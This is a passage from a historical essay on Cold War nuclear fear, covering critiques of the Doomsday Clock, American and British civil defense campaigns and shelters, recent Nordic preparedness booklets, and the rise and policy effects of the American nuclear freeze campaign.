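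Close calls are the main evidence that avoiding nuclear war took luck. In September 1983 a Soviet lieutenant colonel, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of incoming American missiles and judged that it was false. The Clock stood at four minutes to midnight, and the board moved it to three in 1984 without knowing about the incident. Another officer might have passed the warning up the chain of command. But an optimist can answer that Petrov and Arkhipov were part of how the system worked, and that officers' reluctance to start a nuclear war is itself a safeguard. This disagreement can't be settled because nobody knows how many officers in their positions would have done the same.

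To show that people heeded a warning, one must show that someone with power acted differently because of it and that the change reduced the danger. Survival alone is not enough evidence. The *Bulletin* makes such a claim about the INF Treaty, but it credits public opposition in Western Europe, not the Clock.

The absence of nuclear war doesn't show whether the *Bulletin*'s warnings were right. The danger may have been real and then reduced, or the board may have exaggerated it. But historians can check the reasons the board gave for a setting. In 1984 it was right that contact between the superpowers had broken down, because the Soviet delegation had just left the arms talks in Geneva. In 2010 it was too hopeful when it moved the hands back a minute and wrote that the world was "poised to bend the arc of history" toward nuclear disarmament. Two years later it moved the hands forward a minute.

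Even if the board's reasons for a setting are true, they do not establish how dangerous the world was, because the board still has to judge how much a broken-off negotiation matters. It could make that judgment easier to test by adding forecasts. For example, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the board worries that countries may resume explosive nuclear tests. If it gave the odds of a test within five years, people could learn something about its judgment without waiting for a war.

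### The hands and the crowds

Public concern did not usually grow after the hands moved toward midnight and shrink after they moved back, as it should have if the Clock drove it. Rabinowitch moved the hands back in 1960, in the middle of the second wave of protest, which continued until the test ban. He moved them forward by five minutes in 1968, but hardly any Americans named nuclear war as a leading problem the next year. The hands stayed at nine minutes to midnight from 1974 to 1980, while worry among American high school seniors rose sharply.

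The Clock's settings seem more likely to have encouraged protest in the early 1980s. The board moved the Clock from seven minutes to four minutes before midnight in 1981, and millions of people protested over the next two years. But the move to three minutes came in 1984, after the freeze campaign's peak, so it cannot have helped to build that campaign.

These dates show that public concern could surge when the Clock had not moved, and that a large move toward midnight could draw little public response. The 1981 setting may still have brought in some recruits. But the *Bulletin* attributed that setting to the invasion of Afghanistan and the new hostility in Washington, which also frightened people directly. The Clock moved only fourteen times during the Cold War, too few for any statistical method to separate its effect from that of the news.

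Protests may also have influenced the Clock. If European protesters helped bring about the INF Treaty, as the *Bulletin* believes, they also helped move the Clock in 1988.

### Studies of its effects

Benedict says that people sometimes make fun of the Clock but pay attention to it. Mecklin, the magazine's editor, finds that people at parties look blank when he describes his job until he mentions the Clock. These stories are good evidence that people recognize the Clock, but not that it changes what anyone thinks about nuclear weapons or has ever led anyone to attend a meeting.

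In *A Timely Prophet?*, the political scientist Vuori (2010) interprets the resets as "securitization" and its reverse. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival that deserves priority over ordinary politics. In Vuori's view, the scientists have used the clock's hands to raise or lower the standing of the threat to humanity. This describes their aim well, but a government or a public can ignore such an attempt.

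Slemrod's study of saving used the Clock's settings to represent public fear, so it could not test whether the Clock had caused that fear. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, found no useful link between the settings and American stock returns. If anything, shares did slightly better when the Clock was closer to midnight, but there were too few settings to be confident of that.

A study by Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig, which Mass General Brigham publicized, compared the Clock's settings with American death rates. Psychiatric Times' *It Is 85 Seconds to a Midnight Global Catastrophe* (2026) reports that settings closer to midnight were associated with more deaths from suicide, substance disorders and accidental injuries. But since 1991 the board has moved the hands back only once, and American overdose deaths rose for much of that time. Any two things that trend in one direction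 for decades will be correlated, and the Clock isn't needed to explain the opioid epidemic.

A better test would compare searches, poll answers and donations just before and after each January announcement. The board moved the hands in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 but not in 2021, 2022 or 2024, so researchers could see whether a move had any effect beyond that of the announcement itself. They would still have to allow for whatever crisis had prompted the move.

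### Critics and replies

The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who helped set the Clock and headed the scientists' group from 2009 to 2018, later became one of its harshest critics. Fortune (2023) reports that he called it "a publicity stunt—and a successful one". He also called it unscientific and said that policy questions now counted for more than scientific ones.

Conservatives have gone further and accused the *Bulletin* of favoring Democrats. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* noted that the last move away from midnight came under Barack Obama. That pattern doesn't hold over the Clock's whole history, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents. But different boards made those decisions, and Krauss's complaint does fit the recent statements. In 2026 the board asked Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war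 on renewable energy". A reader who supports Trump's energy policy may well dismiss what the board says about missiles.

Combining several threats makes the Clock's setting hard to interpret, even for readers who agree with the board about each threat. The University of Notre Dame (2023) describes the inclusion of climate change as one of the *Bulletin*'s most controversial decisions, partly because the climate changes over decades. A nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon. If the nuclear danger fell while the climate got worse, the hands might not move, and nobody could tell from the setting that the nuclear danger had fallen. Some of Benedict's board and the *Chicago Tribune* feared that the change would dilute the message. She replied that the founders had always cared about many technologies. The magazine had also run a cover story on global warming as early as 1978. These points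 support the *Bulletin*'s interest in the climate more than they support combining the climate and the bomb in one number.

The board also has little room left to move the minute hand closer to midnight. In 1991 it had to put the hand outside the part of the face that Langsdorf had drawn, but it cannot extend the face past midnight. It began counting in seconds in 2020. In 2025 it moved the hand by one second and explained that even so small a move indicated extreme danger. At the 2026 pace of four seconds a year, the clock would reach midnight in about 21 years. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis broke out before then, the board could hardly repeat its five-minute move of 1968.

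Repeated warnings may also wear people out. When the board set the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight in 2023, one Twitter user replied that it was "about lunchtime". Anders Sandberg, who studied threats to humanity at Oxford, argued in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" could induce paralysis and that people do better with smaller problems they can solve. These remarks don't show that the public has grown tired of the Clock. But Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of fear-appeal experiments and found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, so the board has little reason to expect much from moving the Clock a few seconds closer to midnight.

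The *Bulletin* answers that it wants to spur action, not spread fear, according to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Its president, Alexandra Bell, calls the Clock "a call to action" and insists that there is still time. Rabinowitch described the magazine's purpose more bluntly, as "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". If action is the aim, the remedies matter more than the number of seconds. In 2026 the board named several, including new arms talks between Washington and Moscow and a ban on creating synthetic "mirror life", but nearly all were for governments to carry out. It asked citizens only to insist that their leaders act, and did not explain how.

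## Civil defense and official reassurance

From 1950 American officials asked citizens to practice taking cover, store food and water, build shelters and, by the early 1980s, prepare to leave their cities. These civil defense measures were in effect a fear appeal with a remedy attached, whereas the *Bulletin* gave its readers a warning and very little to do about it. A shelter, like sunscreen, also protects its owner whatever the neighbors do. Judging by the health experiments, the message should have persuaded people easily, but very few Americans built shelters.

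### What officials told Americans

In its first survival booklet, from 1950, the federal government advised readers to ignore "loose talk of imaginary weapons a hundred or a thousand times as powerful", according to History Hit's *Cold War Literature on Surviving an Atomic Attack*. The United States tested a bomb that powerful less than four years later.

Schoolchildren learned to "duck and cover", which meant dropping to the floor at a flash of light and shielding the head and neck. A 1952 film taught the drill with a cartoon turtle named Burt, who pulls into his shell. The philosopher Guy Oakes says in *Mobilizing for World War III* that the early films relied on a "conventionalization argument", which held that if an atomic attack was much like the bombing raids of the Second World War, the methods Londoners had used in the Blitz would work again. A later television series treated fallout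 as a kind of household dust that a family could clean up with ordinary cleansers and a Geiger counter.

Adults rehearsed for nuclear war in Operation Alert, a national exercise the government held every year from 1954. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) describes the 1955 exercise, in which planners assumed 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. President Eisenhower and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 secret sites, and reporters got their news from a White House press center in Richmond, Virginia. In 1956, a hospital in Canton, Ohio, practiced an evacuation with Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts playing the patients, and women's groups in a small Missouri town served stew and "hot corn flakes" to pretend refugees from St. Louis.

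The emphasis then moved to home shelters. On July 25, 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans on television to prepare to protect their families. Federal officials offered financing for shelters. In a public film that CBS News' *Almanac* quotes, a handyman named Walt says he and his wife could live in his new shelter "very comfortably for at least two weeks".

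### Enough fear, but not too much

Oakes argues that civil defense had more to do with deterrence than with rescue. It had to persuade Americans that they could survive a nuclear attack and go back to something like their old lives. Without that belief, the public would not risk a nuclear war, and Soviet leaders would not take the American threat seriously unless the public seemed willing to take that risk.

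The officials therefore needed to control how frightened people were. People who felt no fear would not volunteer, train or pay for anything, but those who felt too much might panic in an attack, or decide beforehand that no policy was worth a nuclear war. *Exposed to Nuclear Energy*, which draws on a later book by Oakes, describes the aim as "nuclear fear" without "nuclear terror". Project East River, a 1952 government study, similarly called for training Americans out of both extreme panic and total complacency, according to Falzone (2012) in *Civil Defense Research*.

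Officials feared panic more than the evidence justified. Val Peterson, who ran the civil defense agency under Eisenhower, wrote in a 1953 magazine article that Americans were the most panic-prone people on earth. But American investigators had already studied bombed populations and found them surprisingly steady. Ghamari-Tabrizi recounts in *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War* their findings that German civilians kept working efficiently as long as they had the means, and that thousands of people returned to Hiroshima the day after the bombing to look for relatives. At a military conference on disasters in 1950, Frank Fremont-Smith suggested that there was still no civil defense plan because the awfulness of a third world war had "paralyzed" people "in fairly high quarters".

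Eisenhower's private statements are the best evidence for Oakes's argument. After the 1955 exercise, he told his cabinet that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" following an attack like the one simulated. In January 1956 he read a study of two imagined wars, one with a month's warning. The warning made no significant difference to American losses. He wrote in his diary that recovery would be "a business of digging ourselves out of ashes", but the public exercises and cheerful publicity continued.

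So the reassurance continued after the president stopped believing it, but that doesn't mean everyone involved was insincere. By Oakes's own account, senior officials still had confidence in the program in 1953 and 1954, and many local volunteers surely kept theirs. A president could also believe that a nuclear war would wreck the country and still want to save some of its people.

### Would shelters have saved lives?

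American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* explains that supporters argued shelters could protect people several miles or more from the explosion, for whom the great danger was fallout. Earth, brick and concrete block its radiation. Supporters did not claim that a basement would protect anyone close to the explosion.

The physics behind this is sound. By a standard rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its level with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Suppose the fallout is very heavy, and an hour after an attack the level outside a house is 1,000 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure). The level will be about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks, which is why Walt stocked his shelter for two weeks. Someone who spent those two weeks in the open would receive about 3,500 roentgens, and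 450 is enough to kill about half the people exposed. Three feet of packed earth stops all but about a thousandth of the radiation, so a family sheltering under it would receive 3 or 4 roentgens.

Ducking also made some sense, because a person a few miles from the explosion would see the flash several seconds before the blast arrived and filled the room with broken glass.

Estimates of how many lives civil defense would save depended heavily on assumptions. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put American deaths from a large Soviet attack at 20 million to 160 million. Much of that range came from different assumptions about the targets and how many people had taken shelter or left the cities. Reagan administration officials later said that, with a good evacuation, about 80 percent of Americans could survive.

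Critics replied that the two weeks underground would be easier than what came after. In a 1962 article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On*, the military writer Hanson Baldwin warned that survivors might come out into an area they could not live in for months or years. The numbers above support his warning for the worst-hit places, where a family that left its shelter after two weeks and then lived in the open would receive more than 300 roentgens in the following month, enough to make some of them ill.

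Protecting people from blast would have cost much more than protecting them from fallout. In *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs*, Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues (1964) set out the options that a Pentagon official had presented to Congress. Fallout shelter for the whole population would have cost $2.1 billion, or about $11 a person. Adding some blast protection in the likely target areas raised the total to about $20 billion. The cheaper program would have protected people who lived far from the targets, but a large share of Americans lived in the target areas.

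Oakes objects more broadly that civil defense is possible only when it is unnecessary. He points out that officials told survivors to wash off radioactive dust with long hot showers, but a shower needs a working water plant, open roads and employees who turn up for work. His conclusion is too simple, because a town a hundred miles downwind of a missile base could have had lethal fallout and working plumbing. The objection is much stronger for an attack on hundreds of cities at once, which is what planners came to expect.

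### What people built and what they believed

*One Nation Underground* reports that by 1960 most Americans had neither prepared for nuclear war nor thought about doing so, partly because they considered civil defense the government's job. Kennedy's speech changed that for a few months. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019) reports that the number of officially approved shelter dealers rose from 51 in July 1961 to 351 in December, and that thousands of unapproved dealers joined them. A Las Vegas swimming pool company turned a pool design upside down and sold it as a shelter. Within two years, an estimated 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy.

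Nobody seems to know how many shelters Americans built. The Saturday Evening Post puts the number at about 200,000. Neatorama's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* (2018) says that 1.4 percent of Americans had one in 1962, and a national survey of 1,434 people by Nehnevajsa and colleagues found that 2.2 percent did in mid-1963. In a country of about 55 million households, those percentages imply roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million shelters. But the survey's 2.2 percent is only about 32 people, and some of them may have counted a basement corner stocked with canned food. By any of these counts, at least 97 percent of households had no shelter.

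Some of the others were fatalists. Design Observer quotes one person who asked a pollster, "Why should we do anything?", reasoning that the bomb would kill everyone anyway. Tom Baulk wrote to the civil defense office in November 1961 to ask why he would want to buy "a tomb for the wife and kid".

But fatalism can't have been the whole explanation. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt* describes a survey from the early 1960s in which 67 percent said shelters cost more than most families could afford. Only 11 percent agreed that an attack would destroy the country's morale so badly that it could not rebuild. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* emphasizes that homeowners distrusted the salesmen and disliked the idea of buying safety privately. This fits the 1963 survey, in which 90 percent of respondents wanted the government to mark and stock public shelters. Many people who refused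 to build a backyard shelter apparently still thought public shelters were worth having.

Americans became much less confident that they would survive a nuclear war. Fiske reports that in the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983.

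People's expectations changed as the weapons did, and probably would have even if officials had never promised them anything. The shift does not by itself show that the public had seen through its government. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had a small number of atomic bombs and had to deliver them by airplane. By 1982 it had tens of thousands of warheads, many of them on missiles that no one could shoot down.

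### Refusing to take cover

In 1955 New York State made it a crime to ignore an Operation Alert drill, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. When the sirens sounded on June 15, twenty-eight pacifists stayed on the benches in City Hall Park. Among them were Dorothy Day, editor of the *Catholic Worker*, and the minister A. J. Muste. The police arrested all of them, along with a shoeshine man who had stopped for a drink of water. A magistrate called the pacifists "murderers" who had contributed to the deaths of the three million New Yorkers theoretically killed in the drill.

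The protesters objected to the drill on two grounds. In a letter to the acting mayor, reprinted in their pamphlet *What Happened on June 15?* (1955), they said that such tests created the illusion that the nation could shield its people. In a leaflet quoted by the Zinn Education Project, they called the drill an act meant "to instill fear, to prepare the collective mind for war". If Oakes is right about what the planners wanted, both charges were accurate, although they sound contradictory.

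Few people joined them at first. Millions of New Yorkers took cover that day, according to a newspaper report quoted in Jim and Nancy Forest's *Refusing to Take Shelter*. Day returned year after year, and Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009) dates the last of her five arrests to April 1959. The International Disarmament Institute's *Anti Civil Defense Drill Protests* reports that about a thousand people came to the park in 1960 and that the police arrested only 26 of them. Ammon Hennacy, who phoned Day in the spring of 1955 to propose the first protest, later told the story in the Satyagraha Foundation's *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City*.

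The drills stopped after 1961. Hennacy's title claims a victory, and the crowds must have made the drills embarrassing to repeat. But missiles had also cut the likely warning time from hours to minutes, so there was little point in rehearsing an orderly evacuation. The new administration also preferred shelters.

### Evacuation, shovels and *Protect and Survive*

By the 1970s planners had returned to evacuation. Under a policy called crisis relocation, people in high-risk areas would drive to "host communities" in safer parts of the country during a crisis. *Three Minutes to Midnight* follows the policy from the Nixon to the Reagan administration. It required several days' warning, passable roads, and small towns willing to take in enormous numbers of strangers. It could also provoke a Soviet first strike, because Soviet leaders who saw American cities emptying might conclude that an American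 attack was coming.

In 1981 Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could protect themselves in a nuclear war by digging a hole, covering it with a couple of doors and piling three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. Three feet of dirt does shield people from radiation, but not everybody would survive, because these shelters would do nothing for people near the explosions or for survivors with no food, hospitals or clean water. The remark made Jones notorious, a Senate subcommittee called him to explain it, and Scheer titled a book *With Enough Shovels*.

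The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected its evacuation plan in 1981 and sent residents a booklet explaining why they would have nowhere to hide. Dozens of other cities and counties declined to take part in the federal program, and by the mid-1980s the federal government had largely abandoned the idea. Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) lists crisis relocation among the policies that drove Americans to protest, along with the arms buildup and officials' talk of using nuclear weapons.

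The British government had prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, for distribution if war seemed close, but put it on sale in May 1980 after press and television reports about it. Readers were told to whitewash their windows against the heat and to build an "inner refuge" by leaning doors against an inside wall and weighting them with bags of earth. They were to stay there for most of two weeks, and if someone died, they should label the body and move it to another room. This advice might have seemed useful in a crisis, but it looked grotesque in peacetime. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and in 1982 the government called off a national civil defense exercise after many Labour-run councils refused to take part. In 1983 the British Medical Association concluded that the government's method underestimated casualties.

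### Calm, cynicism or protest

Official reassurance probably did calm many people in the 1950s. The strongest evidence comes from the New York protesters, who had good reason to deny it. Their pamphlet admitted that the public generally felt the drills provided a sound defense, although many people had "silent doubts". Some of that confidence lasted into the 1960s. In the 1963 survey, a quarter of respondents felt protected even though they had no shelter of their own. The typical guess at civil defense spending was about $870 million a year, nearly three times what the administration was asking Congress for.

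The same campaign also frightened people. Boyer writes that the government's heavy emphasis on civil defense contributed to the nuclear anxieties of the period. Nobody seems to have questioned the same people before and after a drill, so it is impossible to say whether the campaign reassured people more than it frightened them.

People became cynical when the advice contradicted what they already knew or cost them money. The hole that Jones described was much the same remedy as the handyman's shelter of 1960. But by 1981 the public had heard a great deal about hydrogen bombs and most people no longer expected to survive, so they took Jones's version as a joke or an insult. The exception was survivalists, who still believed in preparing.

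Disbelief alone did not produce protest, however. In 1955 a woman in New York refused to take cover, and when someone shouted that she would move if the attack were real, she replied, "I wouldn't have to. I'd be killed." A fatalist could have said the same thing, and so could Dorothy Day, but they differed over whether anyone could prevent the war. Confidence in survival was presumably already falling in the late 1960s, when the disarmament movement had almost disappeared, so people who lost faith in shelters did not necessarily come to believe that political action would work.

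Protest against civil defense seems to have depended on the political circumstances. Pacifists in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia also refused to take shelter in 1955, but officials there ignored them and few people heard about it. In New York, by contrast, refusing was illegal, and a magistrate lost his temper. By 1960, fallout had also caused widespread alarm, and newcomers could join organizations such as SANE. Evacuation planning went on for years under Ford and Carter with far less opposition than in 1982. By then the plan had changed less than the government, whose officials now talked about fighting a nuclear war, so a promise that most people would survive sounded like a reason to expect one.

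### The Nordic booklets

Several northern European governments have recently resumed giving this kind of advice. Sweden sent a booklet called *If Crisis or War Comes* to every household in 2018 and a new edition in late 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Norway mailed its own booklet that year, and Finland published its guide online. The guides cover power cuts, cyberattacks and extreme weather as well as war, and most of the advice is about having enough food, water and heat at home for several days.

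Like the American campaign, the Swedish booklet addresses Moscow as well as the public when it declares that Sweden will never surrender if another country attacks. But people can follow its advice while believing much less than the American campaign required. A week's supply of water is cheap and useful in a snowstorm, and a household can store it without accepting that anyone could win a nuclear war. That may be why these booklets have drawn far less ridicule than *Protect and Survive* did.

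It is harder to tell whether preparedness campaigns change what people do. Most of the Americans whom Lytle and Karl surveyed did not click on a link about preparedness, which takes less effort than storing supplies. Sweden sent its booklet to the whole country, so there were no comparable households without one. Surveys before and after the 2024 mailing would also pick up the effect of nearly three years of news from Ukraine. If the government mailed the next edition to some randomly chosen districts a couple of months before the rest, researchers could compare what people in the two groups had stored.

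## The American nuclear freeze campaign

By the early 1980s, most Americans doubted that civil defense would help them survive a nuclear war. The nuclear freeze campaign offered them a way to help prevent one. Many were already frightened. In September 1981, according to Cortright, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 percent rated the chances as good or certain. They still needed a specific demand to make of their government, and the defense researcher Randall Forsberg had written one in 1980.

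### Forsberg's proposal

Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed a common goal they could reach. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes her December 1979 speech to Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition whose main backers wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. She told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

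Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Reductions would come later. Politicians had suggested freezes before, including President Johnson in the 1960s and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, in 1979. Forsberg's proposal was broader than Hatfield's, which covered only deployment.

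Opponents could not easily dismiss Forsberg's freeze as surrender because it was bilateral. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would fall behind if both stopped. She had also judged the public correctly. Fiske found that most Americans favored a mutual freeze but did not want their own country to freeze alone.

The proposal was also simple. Boyer described how acronyms and secret data shut ordinary citizens out of the nuclear debate in the 1960s, but a person could support the freeze without knowing how one missile differed from another. Because Forsberg aimed at the whole arms race, her supporters did not risk defeating one weapon only to see another replace it.

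The freeze proposal's simplicity left hard questions unanswered, such as how each side would check that the other had complied. The Texas Observer (1982) called the proposal "deceptively simple" but described this as an opportunity as well as a problem, since it could draw citizens into a debate most had avoided.

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large national organizations, then middle-class America, and only after that take the issue into elections.

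### From three districts to a third of the electorate

Activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze question on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts, to the dismay of the movement's leaders. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped run the campaign. The freeze won 59 percent of the vote and carried 59 of the 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan won in the presidential election. Many people must have voted for both Reagan and the freeze, so the freeze could attract his supporters without costing him their votes.

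The first national conference met in March 1981 and chose Kehler as coordinator. The organizers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis, to show that the campaign belonged to the heartland. By the end of the year it had tens of thousands of new activists in 43 states, according to Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*

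The Reagan administration then gave people new reasons to join. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration if war broke out in Europe. Reagan told reporters he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons against troops in the field without either one escalating to all-out war.

Peterson thinks the recession mattered too. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982, while Reagan was raising military spending and cutting social programs. In Michigan and New Jersey, the freeze measures also called for spending the savings on civilian needs. Some people who voted for a freeze were probably voting against the president's budget as well. But the recession can't explain the result in Massachusetts, which came before Reagan took office.

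In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On June 12, demonstrators marched to Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Wittner and Maar put the crowd at nearly a million, while an FBI official told Congress it was about 500,000.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties. These places held about a third of the American electorate, more voters than had ever been presented with a single issue. The freeze won in all of those states except Arizona and in all but three of the localities.

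California had the closest of the well-known contests, with the freeze passing by 52 to 48 percent. Supporters gathered some 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising. In one commercial, Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon played poker with matches on a floor covered in gasoline. Charlton Heston replied for opponents that nobody could verify a freeze and that the Soviet Union would not honor one.

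### What books, doctors and bishops told people to do

Publishers brought out more than a hundred books on nuclear fear between 1980 and 1982. The most prominent was Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which described in detail how a nuclear war might end human life. Schell wanted all nations to disarm completely and settle their disputes without war, but he left it to others to work out how. Witte's theory would predict that such a book would leave readers trying to control their fear. The freeze offered readers a first step they could take at a town meeting.

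Physicians for Social Responsibility told audiences that doctors could do very little for the victims of a nuclear war, so the only useful response was to prevent one. Helen Caldicott also campaigned for the freeze, and people who heard her lecture on burns and radiation sickness could act by signing local activists' petitions. Without the freeze campaign, the doctors' message could have left people as helpless as before.

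The Catholic bishops had the most authority with people who would never have gone to a peace rally. Their pastoral letter of May 1983, *The Challenge of Peace*, called for "clear public resistance to the rhetoric of 'winnable' nuclear wars". They accepted deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. They asked Catholics to pray for peace and to fast and give up meat on Fridays, which anyone could start doing immediately without government action.

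Maar and Peterson say the bishops endorsed the freeze. Cortright says they never explicitly endorsed the campaign's proposal, but notes that they supported "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear weapons, which was almost exactly what Forsberg had asked for. Most large Protestant denominations and the Synagogue Council of America also supported a freeze. The television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned hard against the freeze, but a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored it by more than three to one.

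### Wide support, few participants

Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent of respondents favored a freeze and 20 percent opposed it, almost the same as the year before. The table compares that support with what people did, assuming an adult population of about 170 million.

| | Number of people | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Favored a freeze in polls | About 120 million | 72% |
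| Signed the national petition | 2.3 million | 1.4% |
| Attended the New York rally | 500,000 to 1 million | 0.3–0.6% |
| New activists by the end of 1981 | Tens of thousands | Less than 0.1% |

For every person who signed the petition, about fifty others favored a freeze but did not sign. Many of them may never have seen the petition. In March 1982, when *Newsweek* found 60 percent in favor of a freeze, 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. Klandermans and Oegema would say that recruiters had not yet reached these people. The ballot measures reached people who would never join anything, because voters already at the polls could support the freeze in a few seconds.

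Much of the support was also shallow. Californians narrowly approved the freeze on the same day they elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate. The narrow margin suggests that some supporters changed their minds once they heard the arguments about verification and Soviet cheating, though California may also have differed from the country as a whole.

One California activist complained that the money spent on commercials had not built networks "that can generate 100 letters at a moment's notice". Advertising could win an election, but the campaign would need those letters when Congress began to rewrite the freeze proposal.

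### What the White House documents show

*The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* reports that until the end of 1981, the Reagan administration worried more about protests in Europe than at home. In staff papers from the following spring, officials repeatedly expressed alarm about the freeze campaign. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of Reagan's presidency. Red Cavaney, who handled relations with outside groups, warned that the campaign would be very hard to neutralize and advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to use the word "freeze" for its own policy to co-opt part of the movement.

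Officials then organized a response. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, told Wittner years later that he had chaired a group from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and sent its members around the country to speak against the freeze. Elizabeth Dole's office ran a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" before that state's vote. After the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote, an unsigned memo proposed using the issue of abortion to divide the bishops.

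Reagan also blamed Moscow, telling reporters in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" the movement. A memo from Clark, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder of staff papers *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982*, assured him that FBI testimony supported this. An FBI official had told Congress that Soviet front groups and American Communists helped plan the New York rally, but he added, in a passage that Clark quoted, that he would not attribute the large turnout to them. An FBI report released in March 1983 concluded that the Soviet Union did not control the movement.

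The documents show that senior officials took the freeze seriously and wanted to defeat it, but they treated it mostly as an electoral and public relations problem. Peterson found no sign that they seriously considered adopting it. Reagan's diary does not mention the New York rally, though it records the movie he watched that day. The record also has gaps. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) lists a one-page memo on the freeze from Clark to the chief of staff, James Baker, which archivists withheld as classified when they processed the folder in 2011.

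### Did the freeze change policy?

Wittner and Maar argue that the movement pushed Reagan toward negotiation. Their best evidence is how quickly he changed his language. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982. On April 17, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." His aides were advising him to be conciliatory in the same weeks, so the protests very probably influenced what he said.

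It is harder to show that the freeze campaign influenced what Reagan did. Wittner cites Secretary of State George Shultz, who recorded Reagan saying in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that Reagan was thinking about public pressure, but he had disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. The military buildup continued, and arms talks produced no agreement during his first term.

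Many conservatives credit the buildup itself. Reagan believed that more American weapons would eventually persuade the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts, and deep cuts did follow. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. The timing supports this view, because the protests and the buildup had both gone on for years without producing a treaty. Wittner replies that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev, who met with freeze leaders and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. But Gorbachev also had diplomatic reasons to flatter Western activists, so his statements alone don't establish how much they influenced him.

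Wittner adds that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, as Forsberg had asked. By then, however, the Soviet Union was collapsing. The freeze campaign probably made it politically risky for Reagan to sound indifferent to arms control and easier for him to negotiate later, while the change in Moscow gave him a willing negotiating partner.

Some critics thought the freeze would have been a mistake even if it had succeeded. The columnist Charles Krauthammer considered it strategically empty. One argument for that view is that peace depends less on the number of weapons than on whether either side could gain by striking first. A complete freeze would block dangerous new missiles, but it would also stop a country from replacing vulnerable missiles with ones that could survive a surprise attack.

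The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) claims that the Soviet Union had deployed at least nineteen new or upgraded strategic missiles since 1971, compared with three for the United States. If so, a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead and leave Moscow little reason to negotiate reductions. But this count leaves out much of American nuclear strength. Peterson describes a Soviet advantage in land-based missiles and an American advantage at sea and in the air.

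The objection about verification was stronger. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads a factory was making. A Soviet diplomat had reportedly said that his government would accept inspections under a comprehensive agreement, but nobody had tested the offer. Forsberg's proposal was a poor substitute for a treaty, though its supporters could reasonably answer that negotiators should work out the details.

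### Why the campaign declined

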